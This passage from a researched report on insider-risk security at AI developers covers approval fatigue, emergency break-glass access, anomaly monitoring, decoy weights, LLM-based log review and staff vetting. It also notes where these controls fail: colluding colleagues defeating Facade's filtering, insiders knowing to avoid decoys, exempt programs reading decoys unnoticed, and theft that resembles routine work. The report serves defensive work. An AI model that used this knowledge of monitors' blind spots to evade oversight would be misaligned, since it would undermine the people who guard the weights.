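The custodian rule has a similar weakness. If a company has only four custodians, everyone who works with weights will soon know who they are, and an outsider may find out. The company can keep the list confidential and train more custodians than it needs, but each extra custodian is another person with the highest access.

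### How many requests before approval becomes a habit

No study seems to have established how many access requests a person can judge well in a day. Evidence from other fields suggests that attention falls when warnings are frequent and real problems are rare. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts on their computers, though many overrides were justified. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images for a target object missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, but 30% of the time when only 1% did.

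False requests for weights are probably much rarer than that. If 100 engineers each make two requests a week, approvers see about 10,000 a year. If one of those is false and ten approvers split the requests evenly, each approver will see a false one about once a decade. Approvers who have correctly approved thousands of requests in a row have little reason to expect the next one to be false.

The same workload comes to about 40 requests per working day, or four per approver. At five minutes per request, each approver would spend 20 minutes a day, which seems manageable. One person handling all 40 would need more than three hours, and most people would start to skim. About five requests a day per person is a sensible starting limit, but it is a guess that each company should revise after measuring its own approvers.

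Approval times are an easy way to check whether approvers read requests. Somebody who approves most requests within ten seconds can't be reading them. A developer can also insert harmless false requests, with the approvers' advance agreement and no punishment for mistakes. Ten a month would give each approver about one, often enough that they would expect them. If approvers accepted six of the 120 false requests in a year, the measured error rate would be 5%, and the true rate would probably be between about 2% and 11%.

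Reducing the number of approval requests may help more than urging reviewers to concentrate. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues bans interactive programming in the areas that hold weights and requires staff to test and sign all code before it runs there. Reviewers can then examine a program properly once instead of approving a new session every time someone uses it.

### Emergencies

Any approval rule will eventually block something urgent, so developers also need break-glass access, which bypasses the rule in an emergency. Attackers will want to invoke it too, so developers have to decide in advance what counts as an emergency.

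In February 2020, the lock on one of ICANN's safes failed the day before a root key ceremony. Kühne's *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* recounts that opening the safe took about 20 hours of drilling over two days. Then the pandemic kept the outside keyholders from travelling. The designers had allowed for ceremonies without the minimum number of keyholders, but ICANN (2020) acknowledged that the exact conditions for this "had not been well defined".

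Four outside keyholders transferred their credentials to ICANN's staff and took part remotely. Since three credentials were enough to activate the key, staff could have activated it with no outsider in the room. The organisers reduced the risk by expanding remote participation, and signed enough material for nine months instead of three to avoid repeating the arrangement soon. The improvisation was reasonable and took place in public, but a company under attack at night would have less time to think and no one watching.

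The Air Force is clearer about what an emergency permits. Commanders may depart from specific safety rules but must report it as soon as practical, and no one may ever use a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order. A war exercise does not count as an emergency, so the two-person rule still applies. An AI developer could likewise let an on-duty engineer repair a failing storage system without normal approval, but never let anyone use break-glass access to send weights outside the company or change the list of approvers.

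One person should be able to take actions that only reduce access, such as suspending an account, cutting a network connection or stopping a transfer of weights, because waiting for a second approver could give a thief the time they need. The worst likely result of a mistake is an interruption. Restoring access should take two people.

For the emergencies that do require opening the weights, two on-duty engineers from different teams could each hold half of the credential. Using it would immediately alert the security team and every custodian, and the access would end after an hour or two. Someone who took no part should review the logs the next working day and assess whether the emergency was real. The developer should practise the procedure at least once a year. A drill would reveal a missing credential or a jammed safe before an emergency did, and would give staff less reason to keep a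 private way around the approval system in case it fails.

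## Monitoring privileged staff for unusual behaviour

An engineer can make a truthful request for access, get it approved and then copy more than it covers. The AI developer will find out only if it records what the account did and someone reviews the record. Anomaly monitoring provides this check on how access is used. It matters most for insiders who need no approval because their ordinary work already gives them access to the files.

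### From a log entry to an investigation

To protect weights, a developer needs logs of each login and the device used, each grant of temporary access, each file an account reads, and the amount of data leaving the network. To protect oversight controls, it also needs a record of every change to code and settings. Door badge records and queries to internal AI tools add context, especially when combined with the other logs. At Google, comparing badge records with login locations could have shown that someone else was using Ding's badge.

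Monitoring software compares an engineer's activity with a baseline, which can be their own past few months or the habits of people in the same role. Suppose an engineer usually reads 20 files a week, with a typical variation of five, and reads 60 this week. The increase of 40 is eight times the typical variation, but it could still be routine for someone who moves models between data centres. Baselines by role are unreliable in small groups, because a dozen people with different duties don't clearly show what normal work looks like. Both kinds of baseline are less reliable when somebody changes project.

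The software combines departures from a person's usual behaviour into a score and alerts an analyst when the score passes a threshold. The analyst looks for an innocent explanation, such as an approved transfer, and refers the case to a larger team if they find none. In the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, that team includes lawyers and staff from information security, personnel security, physical security and human resources, and it can suspend access if it sees signs of risk. Monitoring becomes more intensive as a person's access becomes more sensitive.

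### Rules, baselines and language models

Insider-risk programmes used to depend heavily on fixed rules and people reading logs, according to INSA, an American intelligence and security association. Developers now have more methods to choose from.

| Method | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Raises an alert when a stated condition is met, such as a read of the weights without an approved request | Few false alarms if the rule is narrow | Misses anything its designers did not foresee |
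| Statistical baseline | Ranks activity by how unusual it is for that person or role | Can find new kinds of attack | Flags innocent changes and misses theft that resembles normal work |
| Language-model review | Reads logs and messages together and produces a written verdict | Can connect different kinds of event over several days | Accuracy varies greatly between models |

Rules and baselines work best together. Rules should cover the few actions that are almost never legitimate, and security teams can use baselines to look for other unusual behaviour.

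### Sixty false alarms for one thief

A hypothetical developer has 500 privileged staff, one of whom steals data during one month of the year. Its monitoring has a 90% chance of detecting the thief that month, and a 1% chance each month of wrongly flagging each innocent staff member.

The year contains 500 × 12 = 6,000 person-months, and the thief is active in one of them. The other 5,999 produce about 60 false alarms, compared with an expected 0.9 true ones. A given alert therefore has about a 1.5% chance of being real (0.9 ÷ 60.9).

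Perfect detection would raise that chance only to 1.6%. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% while keeping detection at 90% would raise it to 13%, but in practice a method with fewer false alarms usually misses more thieves. The invented figures below show this trade-off.

| Method | Chance of detecting the thief | False alarms per person-month | False alarms a year | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
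| Broad anomaly score | 90% | 1% | 60 | 1.5% |
| Narrow rule on access to weights | 60% | 0.1% | 6 | 9% |
| Decoy weights | 30% | 0.01% | 0.6 | 33% |

Sixty false alarms a year is a manageable workload. At half a day each, they would take one analyst about 30 working days. They would burden the monitored staff more, because about 11% of innocent people would come under suspicion at least once in a given year (1 − 0.99^12).

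The developer could investigate only when the broad score and the narrow rule both raise an alert. If their errors were independent, this would detect the thief 54% of the time and produce one false alarm about every 17 years. But the errors would not be independent, because an engineer moving a model to a new data centre could easily trigger both alerts.

### Decoy weights

A decoy is a file that looks like model weights, placed where a thief might search. No one needs it for work, so any attempt to read it is suspicious. Non-binding plans published in October 2024 alongside Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) included fake model weights for "high precision detection" of unauthorised access.

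Some false alarms would remain, because backup programs and search tools open files automatically and a curious engineer may open the decoy. The security team can exempt known programs, but it has to protect the list of exemptions, because an intruder who controls an exempt program could read the decoy unnoticed.

Decoy files are best at detecting outsiders. Someone who has taken over a help desk or engineering account must search for the weights and may copy whole folders, including the decoys. An engineer who works with the real files knows where they are and can ignore the decoys. The developer should therefore move the decoys from time to time and tell very few people about them.

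### What Google's system detected

*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) reports the most realistic published test of a statistical baseline. Google has used the Facade system since 2018 to look for unusual access to documents, data tables and internal websites. The system describes each document by who has opened it before, not by its contents. It describes each employee by job type, length of service and colleagues, whom it infers from shared meetings, code reviews, managers and budgets.

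Facade learns by comparing real events with invented ones that pair one employee's action with another employee's description. In theory, its ranking follows a ratio called lift, which is how common an action is among similar employees divided by how common it is across the company. Suppose 0.1% of all document openings at a company involve chip designs. If the share among chip engineers is 5%, the lift is 50, and the action looks ordinary for them even though it is rare across the company. If the share among payroll clerks is 0.001%, the lift is 0.01, and the action looks very unusual.

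To test Facade, 15 Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. Some sought AI research, including source code and model weights. Each day, Facade ranked employees by their activity over the previous week. With ten investigations a day, it would have detected three or four of the 15, assuming that investigators recognised every attacker they examined.

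Ten investigations a day is very few for a company with more than 100,000 employees. But even if all 15 attackers had been active in the same fortnight, only about 2% to 4% of the investigations would have found one. With a single attacker, the share would have been roughly 15 times lower.

The test also favoured Facade, because the volunteers went outside their usual work. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't detect malicious acts that look like everyday ones, and call it unsuitable for catching a rogue employee who takes files relevant to their own job. Ding, who fits that description, began copying files in 2022, when Facade had been running for four years. Google has not said whether Facade flagged him.

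Facade removes alerts when several people with similar colleagues do similar things at about the same time, since they probably share a business reason. This greatly reduced false alarms for internal websites. Like multi-party approval, this filtering relies on an attacker finding it much harder to control several people than one, so a group of colluding colleagues could defeat both.

### Why results on the CERT dataset may not transfer

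Companies rarely share their logs, so most researchers cannot test their methods on real ones. They instead use the CERT Insider Threat dataset from Carnegie Mellon University, which simulates the logins, emails, file access, web visits and device use of a fictional workforce, with a few attackers added.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chimera*, found that existing detectors averaged an F1 score of 0.99 on the CERT dataset. F1 combines the share of attacks found with the share of alerts that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Yu and colleagues then used AI agents to simulate a 20-person organisation in three industries, with 15 kinds of insider attack. On this more varied data, the average fell to 0.83. The detectors also did much worse when the test data differed from their training data.

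One likely reason is that CERT's creators generated its innocent employees' behaviour by random sampling. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that real staff are far less predictable, so tests on CERT may understate false alarms. *HBEE* (2026) adds that the data predates tools such as Slack and GitHub and includes few malicious users. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) points out that scores that papers report for different releases of CERT, or for different units such as a day or a person, are not directly comparable.

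Attacks are also far too common in many tests. The language-model system in *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) detected 98.7% of malicious entries in one CERT release, with a 2.2% false-alarm rate, and 93.3% of its alerts were correct. Those figures imply that almost a quarter of the entries tested were malicious. If one entry in 10,000 were malicious, only about one in 220 of the same system's alerts would be correct. Attacks also make up about a fifth of the log entries in the simulation by Yu and colleagues. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used a more realistic 1%, but its logs were also synthetic.

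### Language models as investigators

Li and colleagues also deployed their system at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. Several language models vote on each log entry, and models with a better record have more influence. The system closes routine cases, can cut off an employee's network access in serious ones, and refers the rest to engineers or security experts. Li and colleagues estimate from past logs that it reduces manual review by about 90%. They do not report how many threats it missed there, so the reduction is little evidence of how well it detects them.

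The rate of false alarms depends heavily on the choice of model. With the same instructions on the same CERT data, DeepSeek-V3 wrongly flagged 2.2% of innocent entries and Llama 3.3 flagged 64%.

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten models on 51 days of records from a simulated company. Before any of the simulated insiders began to misbehave, eight models each flagged about 2% of innocent employees, another flagged 6%, and Llama 3.3 flagged 81%. The 2% is one person out of 48, so these rates are imprecise.

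One of Flynt's scenarios resembles the help-desk attacks. An insider makes a deceptive phone call, and 17 minutes later someone logs in to the account of an employee called Chris from an unfamiliar device and a home internet address. All ten models connected the call with the login, but eight classified Chris as a suspect. Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 cleared him because he was also working normally that day from his usual device. Newer models may make this mistake less often, but a developer should test for it before letting a model suspend anyone, because staff will stop reporting suspicious calls if they expect to become suspects.

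Flynt also found that requiring two separate warning signs, a common way to reduce false alarms, can hide real mistakes. The main detection stage had this requirement, so it ignored an employee who had only published a password in a code change. Catching that error required a separate scan for exposed passwords.

### Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal

The most ambitious public plan for monitoring an AI developer's staff is in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026). By 1 January 2027, the company aims to keep full records of its critical development work in one place and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. It wants to prevent theft and sabotage, and to make sure nobody has manipulated the training of its models.

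The goal covers AI systems as well as people. This is sensible, because AI agents now do much of the work the records would describe, and a baseline like Facade's doesn't work for them. Facade describes users by their human colleagues, and an agent has no manager or meetings in the usual sense.

Anthropic logged 12 updates to the roadmap between April and 19 October 2026, and none mentions progress on this goal. The October update kept the January date and reported that the company had finished a different goal, on testing its own safeguards, ahead of schedule. Some of the records probably exist already, since Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed automatic monitoring of internal use of its coding tool, Claude Code, and monitoring of proposed code changes.

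Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether Anthropic has met the goal. The goal's title refers only to "moving toward" such a state, and the public version does not define critical activities or concerning behaviour, or explain who would review the AI's findings or what an accused employee could do. All full-time employees can read the unredacted version, which may answer some of these questions, but Anthropic does not say it shares that version with contractors. The company could publish its false-alarm rate and the share of simulated insiders it detects without revealing what it monitors.

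### Warnings that organisations explained away

An accurate alert does little good if the people who receive it accept the first innocent explanation. Bunn and Sagan (2014) studied this problem in nuclear security and related fields in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*. They report that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, and they warn managers not to assume that staff will interpret red flags correctly.

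Nidal Hasan, an American army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Colleagues had heard him defend extremist violence, but his superiors praised him in formal reviews and the army promoted him six months before the attack. Investigators had seen his emails to an extremist preacher and had decided they fitted his academic research.

Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, had told a colleague about his paranoid thoughts but kept his access. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people. Ivins helped the FBI analyse the evidence, much as Williams later investigated his own leak at Trenchant. The FBI concluded that Ivins had sent the letters. He died before any trial, and a scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

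The base-rate example helps explain why sensible people dismiss warnings. If 1.5% of alerts are real, an analyst who dismisses every alert will be right 98.5% of the time. Cases like these also look clearer in hindsight, because many people hold odd views or have a mental illness and never harm anyone.

Investigators should check an employee's innocent explanation against records the employee doesn't control. Google, for example, could have searched Ding's past activity before it closed its first inquiry. A developer could require such a search for every alert involving model weights, and keep closed alerts on file so that a second alert about the same employee prompts a review of both.

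### Privacy and labour law

Personnel records can make monitoring more accurate, because conflict at work sometimes precedes insider crime. The American guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on recommends using these records, but warns of serious privacy concerns and advises involving lawyers.

Developers can't run the same monitoring programme in every country. In 2017, the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Romanian engineer whose employer had read his private messages, partly because the national courts had not established whether the employer had warned him beforehand. In Germany, an employer with a works council needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that monitors staff.

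Google limits Facade to corporate systems and excludes personal accounts, general web browsing and private meetings, according to Kantchelian and colleagues. Delaney and colleagues want developers to tell regulators, in confidence, how many people they flag, as far as employment and privacy law allow. The drawback of limiting collection is that a system that ignores the content of messages can't detect a recruiter's offer in one. For privileged staff, keeping detailed logs of access to weights is easier to justify than reading their conversations.

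### Bias against foreign staff

Monitoring can discriminate even when it doesn't use anyone's nationality. Suppose 150 of the 500 staff have family abroad, and a rule on foreign logins wrongly flags 3% of them each month but 0.5% of their colleagues. The rule would produce 75 false alarms a year, and 54 of them (72%) would involve the 30% of staff with family abroad.

Monitoring that singles out staff by ethnicity can damage trust. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage, in 2022 after complaints that it had treated people of Chinese descent as suspects. An AI developer that acquires the same reputation will lose researchers, and those who stay may hesitate to report an approach from a foreign government.

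Google checks that certain categories of employees are not over-represented among the people Facade finally flags. This check is harder for small developers because they have fewer alerts to compare. If foreign staff make up 30% of the workforce and receive 24 of 60 alerts in a year instead of the expected 18, the difference could be chance. Small developers should therefore also examine each rule in advance for ways it could unfairly flag one group. For example, they could let staff register their travel, so that a login from abroad raises an alert only if it doesn't match a registered trip.

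### Distrust and whistleblowers

Staff who feel watched may trust their employer less. A 2022 meta-analysis by Ravid and colleagues, covering 94 samples of workers, found that electronic monitoring slightly increased stress and did not improve performance. Workers had better attitudes when monitoring was open and less invasive. Most of this research concerns productivity, so developers should keep security logs out of performance reviews and tell staff what they record. They can keep exact thresholds and decoy locations secret.

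Monitoring poses a more serious danger to whistleblowers. An employee who gathers evidence that a company has hidden a failed safety test may open documents from another project, work late and contact someone outside. In monitoring data, this looks very much like preparation for theft. A company could also deliberately use monitoring to find out who spoke to a regulator.

*Scalable and Ethical Insider Threat Detection through Data Synthesis and Analysis* (2025) used language models to look for signs of insider threat in employees' reviews on job sites. The models disagreed widely with human raters on only five of 385 reviews. This shows that models and people read the tone of a review similarly, but it doesn't show that critical reviewers are more likely to steal anything. A developer that adopted the method would put employees under suspicion for criticising the company.

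The best protection is to limit the purpose of monitoring in writing and enforce that limit. The monitoring team should not be able to search reports made to the company's confidential channel, regulators or lawyers. Investigators should need approval to read a named employee's messages from someone outside both security and that employee's management, such as an independent lawyer. The system should log every search investigators make, since the people who run the monitoring are insiders too. An employee under investigation should be able to tell that lawyer, in confidence, that they were collecting evidence of wrongdoing. The lawyer can then check whether the files the employee opened fit that account before the employee's managers learn of it.

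## Vetting, support and reporting for privileged staff

Monitoring shows what people do with their access. Vetting is meant to identify untrustworthy people before they get access, and later checks are meant to catch those who become untrustworthy afterwards. Neither is reliable, so developers also need to help staff resist pressure and report it early.

### Five sensitivity levels

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, published in March 2026, sets out a detailed scheme for vetting AI staff. A developer would give every position one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to protected models and critical security systems, and would review the levels every year and whenever a job changes.

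| Level | Background checks | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary company access) and 2 | Disclosure form | Confidentiality agreement, acceptance of monitoring |
| 3 | Disclosure form | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Form plus interviews with the employee and referees | Also give notice of travel and acknowledge dual authorisation |
| 5 (custodians of the weights) | Form plus interviews with the employee and referees | Also follow special custodian rules and accept limits after leaving |

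The disclosure form, called a "Private SF-86", is modeled on the questionnaire the US government gives to people who need a security clearance. The company would check the answers against sources a private employer can lawfully use. It would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, or sooner if someone moves to a more sensitive job or monitoring raises a concern.

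If an employee's circumstances change at a random moment, the next scheduled check is on average six and a half months away at the highest level and nine months away at the lowest. Reports of foreign contacts and travel can partly fill that gap. ODNI, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has workable rules for travel. Staff with clearances record an itinerary and correct it when they return, and their agency should refuse a trip only if the risk is unacceptable. A recruited employee will leave the important meeting out of the report, but an honest one who is used to filing reports will find it easier to mention a strange conversation at a conference.

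Limits on staff are harder to enforce after they leave. A former custodian still remembers how the company protects its weights and who approves access, and California generally does not enforce contracts that bar people from joining a competitor. A developer can more realistically withdraw all access on the last day and let former staff keep using its confidential reporting line, since recruiters may approach them too.

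The completed forms also create a risk, because they can be stolen. In 2015, the US government disclosed that intruders had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. A developer's file of its engineers' debts, relatives and foreign friends would be just as useful to someone trying to recruit an insider. The company should therefore collect less from staff at the lowest levels than the draft proposes, and delete what it no longer needs.

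### Why private vetting may not stop a state

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that their scheme is enough. They call private vetting "inherently limited" and list whether it is adequate against states among the draft's main open questions. They consider an attacker that could spend up to $1 billion on one operation and keep the equivalent of 1,000 experts working on it for years. They suggest developers may need government help, through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers.

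Ordinary commercial checks fall well short of the draft. According to *AI Security Priorities*, they typically cover only criminal records and past employment, and can't reveal contacts with foreign intelligence or vulnerability to blackmail. The experts consulted for that agenda ranked enhanced government checks tenth for cost-effectiveness, but not among the ten most important measures.

Government clearances don't solve the problem either. In a 2008 Defense Department study of American spies, Katherine Herbig found that nine of the 11 most recent had held clearances, as The Washington Times (2008) reported. Three of the nine had hidden parts of their past or used false identities or documents when they applied. A better check might have caught those three, but the other six may have had nothing to hide when they applied.

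Delaney and colleagues would let a developer cite thorough vetting, strong deterrents and a low number of flagged staff as evidence that insider risk is low, but they warn that foreign agents are hard to catch even with world-class personnel security. The number of flagged staff is weak evidence on its own, because a company that hardly looks for suspicious behavior will also flag few people. They also want developers to report every case in which staff disregarded security rules, whether or not anyone meant harm. Regulators should not reward developers for reporting few cases, because that would give managers a reason to discourage staff from reporting mistakes.

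### Most known insiders turned after joining

Paul Martin, a former head of the British government's protective security agency, and Sarah Mercer argue in *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) that checks at hiring miss the more common problem. They report that most known insiders became active only after they joined, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. This could be partly because trained infiltrators are better at avoiding discovery, but it fits most of the technology cases, in which the offer, bribe or idea came after the person was hired.

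Martin and Mercer also say that security practitioners still struggle to find valid and reliable predictors of who will turn against their employer, and they call the evidence on the causes of insider risk "flimsy". They recommend "aftercare", meaning continued attention to staff after hiring, including confidential channels for colleagues to raise concerns.

### From vulnerability to harm

The best-known account of how employees turn against their employers is Shaw and Sellers's *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, published in the CIA's journal in 2015. It describes four stages, which tend to occur in order. A person brings a vulnerability to the job, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules or ties to a hostile group. Stress at work, at home or over money makes it worse. The person then behaves in ways that worry colleagues, and the organisation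 either ignores the behaviour or handles it badly. Few people go through all four stages, and good management can stop someone who has started.

Thomas Dolce, a civilian army employee convicted of espionage, described this kind of stress. His mother died suddenly, and about a year later doctors diagnosed his wife with cancer. She died after three years of illness. He said most of his spying took place during those three years.

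Shaw and Sellers cite a 2010 study in which 78% of insiders had experienced a bad event at work, such as a poor review or a conflict, before they first contacted a foreign government. The share rose to 92% by the time they handed over secrets.

These figures are less useful for prediction than they look, because many loyal people have bad reviews too. Suppose one of 500 employees is a spy, and that the spy and 60% of the others had a comparable event over the same period. About 299 innocent people would then share the warning sign, so knowing that someone had such an event would raise the chance that they are the spy from 0.2% to only about 0.3%. A manager should treat the event as a reason to offer help rather than as grounds for suspicion.

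Shaw and Sellers go too far when they write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". Investigators look for flaws after an arrest and usually find some, and insiders who never get caught aren't in the data. The claim would also falsely reassure employers about someone like Williams, the successful manager at Trenchant.

The part of the model about poor management is more useful, because a company can change how it treats people. A chief information officer lost his job for monitoring executives' messages and hacked the company several years later. He said his motive was the angry, humiliating way security staff had treated him. According to Shaw and Sellers, dismissed employees committed more than 80% of the sabotage incidents in a study of critical infrastructure. A developer should therefore end a person's access at the moment of dismissal and conduct the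 dismissal meeting with courtesy. If someone stays on after a serious dispute, a manager should check how they are doing, and the developer should consider temporarily moving them away from the weights on full pay.

Coworkers sometimes know about an insider attack before it happens. In a study of insider attacks on financial companies' systems, other people had specific information about the plan in 31% of cases, and coworkers had it in roughly a fifth. Coworkers may stay silent because they fear retaliation or don't want to ruin a colleague's career, so they need to know that a report can lead to help as well as punishment.

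### What nuclear reliability programmes can predict

Nuclear organisations try to spot deterioration in their staff by assessing them repeatedly. The US Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program puts applicants and employees through an interview, an examination of their mental state, cognitive tests and a questionnaire about psychological symptoms. Under a similar programme, the American military disqualified thousands of people a year from nuclear duties in the 1970s and 1980s, often for drug use, drinking or poor discipline. Nobody knows how many of them would have caused harm, and no published study seems to compare rates of betrayal with and without such a programme.

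Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, reviewed the research for the Defense Department and interviewed nine experts. They found solid evidence that some personality traits and mental health problems are related to insider attacks, but concluded that screening every applicant would be premature. It would be expensive and might put off good candidates, and applicants would shade their answers to get the job. According to the report's preface, the Shaw and Sellers model is descriptive, not predictive. Baweja and colleagues advise starting with the people in the most sensitive positions and reassessing them when colleagues or supervisors raise concerns, because risk changes over a career.

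A developer could reasonably follow that advice for its few custodians, using outside clinicians who tell the company only whether a person is fit for the role. Poorly designed screening can discourage people from getting treatment, which is partly why the US government narrowed its security clearance question about mental health care in 2016. A custodian who hides depression to keep a job is worse off than one who gets help, and is probably easier to exploit.

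### Threats and harassment

Criminal groups have threatened employees to get access. Microsoft reported in October 2023 that Scattered Spider had, in rare instances, phoned and texted people, using their home addresses, relatives' names and physical threats to make them give up company credentials. In January 2026, Mandiant said that groups in the single sign-on campaign had begun to harass victims' staff as part of their extortion. Neither company published enough detail to show how often this happens or whether the threats worked.

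AI developers have also faced threats with no known link to extortion. *WIRED* reported that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 after an alleged threat to its staff from someone who had been associated with an activist group. The company told employees to remove their badges when leaving the building and not to wear clothes with its logo. Constantin mentions a Russian charged with stalking staff at Palantir, an American software company that works for the military. No extortion group is publicly known to have threatened an AI developer's employee to get model weights, but a group that threatens people for a password could try the same for weights.

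### Protecting the person

Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that personnel security, which developers usually present as protection from their staff, should also protect staff from outsiders. He wants clear procedures for telling government agencies about threats, and says that people who could undermine important systems on their own may eventually need special protection.

A developer can reduce the danger to staff more cheaply by making sure that nobody can open the weights alone. If access requires two people in different places, threatening one of them achieves much less. The company should publicize this rule, much as banks put up signs saying that staff can't open the safe, because attackers who believe it have less reason to target an employee.

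Staff who are threatened need a way to signal it while appearing to obey. An engineer could have a second PIN that seems to work normally but alerts a small response team. The system would then show an ordinary delay, such as a request waiting for approval, and release nothing. The team has to respond discreetly, because a visible reaction could put the engineer in more danger. No one seems to have tested such a signal at an AI developer, and staff under stress may forget it unless they practise.

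Attackers may also target an employee's family. A developer can pay for home security, temporary housing and a lawyer, and give relatives a number to call at any hour. It can do much less for parents who live under the government that is making the threat. In that case, it can offer the employee a role without privileged access, at the same pay and without a mark on their record, and report the threat to the authorities if the employee agrees. An employee who expects to lose their career by asking for help may decide that cooperating with the attacker is safer.

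Money problems are easier to solve. Shaw and Sellers list four American spies, including Aldrich Ames of the CIA, who were initially motivated partly by financial stress. A developer could offer confidential debt advice and emergency loans through an outside provider that doesn't report names to the security team. This would not stop an engineer who is already rich, but it could matter a great deal to a help desk contractor, so the developer should extend the offer to suppliers' staff who can reset accounts.

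A company can also make privileged staff harder to identify. Researchers' names appear on papers, and hiding them would be impractical. But job titles, conference biographies and internal directories don't need to show who can open the weights or change a safety filter.

### Reporting without punishment

Anyone who clicks a bad link, resets the wrong account or accepts a suspicious consulting fee has a reason to hide it, which leaves them open to blackmail. If they can admit what they did without losing their job, a blackmailer loses most of their leverage.

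Aviation has used this approach since the 1970s. American pilots and other aviation workers can report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The system has collected more than two million reports. Its protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Its success with honest mistakes is only indirect evidence that the approach would work for people under pressure from a recruiter.

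A developer could promise in writing that nobody will lose pay, rank or employment for promptly reporting an approach, a threat or an honest mistake. The promise should also cover a first improper favour, as long as the employee has not knowingly handed over protected material. The developer may still have to suspend the employee's access for a few days while it investigates. It should do this in every case, so that colleagues don't take the suspension as a sign of guilt.

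The person who takes these reports should not work for the team that investigates insiders. Employees will be reluctant to mention a gambling debt to someone who might add it to their risk score. A separate adviser can explain what will happen next before the employee gives a name. The adviser can also pass the case on when there is a risk to the weights or to someone's safety.

### What developers were doing by November 2026

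Leading AI developers have begun to hire former intelligence and counterintelligence officers. Constantin relays a *Financial Times* report on this hiring, dated 24 November 2026, which relied on a person familiar with each company's plans. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has run its corporate security since August 2025. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring its own staff. It told the newspaper that it also uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring.

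The companies have also divided their buildings. OpenAI closes off some areas with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate zones. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These barriers make it harder for a colleague from another team to leave a recorder in a meeting room, but they don't restrict the people who work inside.

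These measures mostly protect the companies from their staff. The report does not describe duress signals, help with debts or support for threatened families. The companies may offer these privately, and they have good reason not to publish the details of a duress signal, but they could safely announce that help exists and that asking for it won't end a career.

### The dispute over foreign researchers

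American officials have considered a much blunter measure, barring foreign employees of AI companies from the most advanced models. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that an executive order in June 2026 omitted the idea after the industry objected. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign staff. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

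Supporters of exclusion can cite Herbig's research on American espionage. According to History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation*, she found that divided loyalty was the sole or main motive in fewer than one in five cases between 1947 and 1990, but in about half of the cases since then. Foreign governments can also pressure relatives who still live under their control, and an American employer may be unable to check records abroad.

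Opponents can cite the same study, which found, as Secrecy News noted, that 65% of American spies were born in the United States. Of the 11 most recent, four were naturalised citizens and six had foreign relatives, close friends or business ties. Two were recruited and the rest volunteered. Herbig warned that 11 cases are too few to establish a trend.

Herbig's study is a poor test of the proposed ban on foreign persons because it covers espionage by Americans. American export law generally doesn't count citizens or permanent residents as foreign persons, so the ban would not have excluded the naturalised spies she studied. A ban on everyone born abroad would have excluded them, but it would also exclude a large part of the industry's workforce.

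*Just Security* argues for vetting individuals instead of banning foreign persons, mainly because a ban would exclude too much talent. It cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. That figure includes U.S. citizens who were born or educated abroad, so it overstates how many people a ban would affect. It also cites a count in which 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had done their first degree in China, and 72% of China-educated AI researchers worked at American institutions. Some of these researchers would presumably go to work for a competitor in China if American companies shut them out.

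Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 foreign and 50 American engineers can access the weights, and that the chance of betrayal in a year is 0.3% for each foreign engineer and 0.1% for each American. The company would expect 0.2 betrayals a year. Replacing every foreign engineer with an American would halve that to 0.1. So would cutting the access list to 50 people with the same mix of nationalities, and nobody would have to leave the company. A developer could do both, but the smaller list also reduces the risk from Americans and gives outsiders fewer accounts to attack.

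*Just Security* proposes vetting staff according to their access. Most would need only a check of their legal status and government watch lists. People who use unreleased models or run tests involving dangerous weapons would also answer questions about regular travel, business ties and continuing contacts in countries of concern. The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would face something close to a government clearance investigation. In certain cases, American rules on military exports already allow companies to examine contacts in such countries instead of relying on nationality alone.

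Companies can't do all of this vetting themselves. California law requires an employer that orders an investigative report on a candidate from an outside firm to disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because companies shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject.

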